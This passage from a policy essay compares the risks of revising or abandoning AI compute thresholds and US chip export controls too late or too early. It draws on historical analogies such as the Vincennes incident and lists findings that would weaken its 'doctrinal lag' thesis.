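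The European Commission is closer to the conditions Kuo describes. Its small evaluation unit has to cover a growing number of models. Officials under strain may want to replace the threshold with something that takes little work, such as automatic screening by benchmark scores. Screening might well be an improvement, but the Commission should run it alongside the threshold for a year or two before relying on it alone.

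Kuo's warning applies most directly to the Pentagon's hurry to adopt AI. Steckler wants the armed forces to take more risks but argues that they should modernise their testing and oversight rather than eliminate them. Kreps describes an accident that suggests why. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 civilians. Investigators concluded that the ship's Aegis combat system had worked as designed, but that its operators had misread ambiguous signals under stress. Kreps links the misreading to poor preparation for such conditions. A force that skips tests and training to get AI into service sooner gives up effective safeguards for systems that may not work.

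### Comparing the two mistakes

A government can revise a policy too late or abandon it too early, and the damage depends on which policy it is.

Regulators can easily rewrite chip controls, but the consequences are harder to reverse. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved export licence applications for certain chips bound for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The law firm Pillsbury notes that shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed 50% of the volume shipped for use in the United States. BIS could tighten both conditions with another notice, but it couldn't recall chips already delivered.

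Efficiency gains make this worse for some purposes. Suppose a chip works for four years while algorithms become three times as efficient each year. For a fixed task, such as training a model that can help to design a particular weapon, three years of progress make the same chip

3 × 3 × 3 = 27

times as useful as on the day of sale. For the race at the frontier the effect is the opposite, because newer and faster chips soon make the old one less important. A premature sale is therefore a lasting problem if the aim is to deny China specific abilities, and a fading one if the aim is only to stay ahead.

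Keeping the controls after they have stopped working also has effects that are hard to undo. Any factories that Chinese chipmakers build with money from the extra sales won't close if Washington later lifts the controls. Rhodium Group observes that each side of this dispute underrates the drawbacks of the policy it prefers.

Hasty withdrawal also creates confusion, as with the diffusion rule. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that BIS announced it wouldn't enforce the rule, but took a year, until 31 May 2026, to issue guidance confirming that companies with Chinese parents still needed licences wherever they were located. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, says that a decision by Congress's auditors had added to the confusion in the meantime.

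When a regulator revises a threshold late, the lasting harm comes from the dangerous small models it misses, because nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Abandoning the threshold would be worse, since the regulator would lose its early notice of the largest models and still have no better way to find the small ones. It would also take longer to reverse, because the Commission can change the threshold by delegated act within months, while restoring a deleted article would take new legislation. After President Trump revoked the federal reporting order in January 2025, nearly a year passed before California's narrower law took effect.

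| Mistake | Main cost | How easily a government can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Closing gaps in chip controls too late | Chips reach restricted buyers | New rule within months, but the chips stay |
| Dropping chip controls too early | The same, on a larger scale | The same |
| Keeping chip controls that no longer work | Lost sales and stronger Chinese chipmakers | Rule ends quickly, but the factories stay |
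| Revising a threshold too late | Wasted evaluations, and dangerous small models missed | New number within months, but a released model stays public |
| Dropping a threshold too early | No early notice of the largest models | New legislation, probably over a year or more |

While nobody knows how close AI is to building its own successors, dropping chip controls too early seems more dangerous than keeping them too long, because Washington can always allow the sales next year. But the same reasoning would apply every year, so it could justify keeping any control for ever. The argument is sound only if officials also set a date to review the evidence and say what evidence would change their minds.

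### Choosing analogies after the fact

With five historical cases and half a dozen theories to choose from, people can find a precedent for almost any policy. A critic could compare the Commission to the French high command if it keeps its threshold, or to the British tank enthusiasts if it drops the threshold. If chip controls had ended in 2025 and American companies had stayed well ahead, someone could now compare Washington favourably to the German army of the 1920s. Daniels thinks the history of aircraft carriers has lessons for AI, but warns that such analogies are easy to over-generalise.

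US export controls on computers resemble a compute threshold much more closely than interwar tank divisions do. In the 1990s the US government limited exports of powerful computers by their processing speed, and had to raise the limit repeatedly as ordinary computers reached it. This suggests that officials can revise a technical limit quite often when exporters are pressing them to loosen it.

The best protection against picking convenient precedents is to state in advance what would count against the thesis. The lag thesis is that officials keep compute-centred rules because their beliefs haven't caught up with more efficient algorithms. Several findings would weaken it:

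- Companies that lost rented compute in November 2026, and had made little use of distillation, fall well behind during 2027. Compute would then still matter a great deal, and keeping the chip controls would not be lag.
- Commission records show that officials estimated the effect of efficiency on the 10^25 threshold and kept it for some other reason, such as the start of enforcement. The delay would be real, but mistaken beliefs wouldn't be its cause.
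- Large training experiments confirm that efficiency improves by only about 1.57-fold a year. The threshold would then have drifted about fourfold since 2023, a modest error for a first filter.
- The Commission or California's legislature changes its threshold within a few months of reviewing the evidence.

Ordinary politics explains the record so far at least as well as doctrinal lag does. Trade talks, lobbying and a scandal account for the timing of most American changes. The case for doctrinal lag would be much stronger if internal papers showed officials citing China's chip shortage as proof of success while their own tests showed Chinese models catching up. It would also be stronger if, after another efficiency shock, the Commission's technical staff recommended a new threshold and their superiors rejected it because they still believed that only very large training runs could be dangerous.
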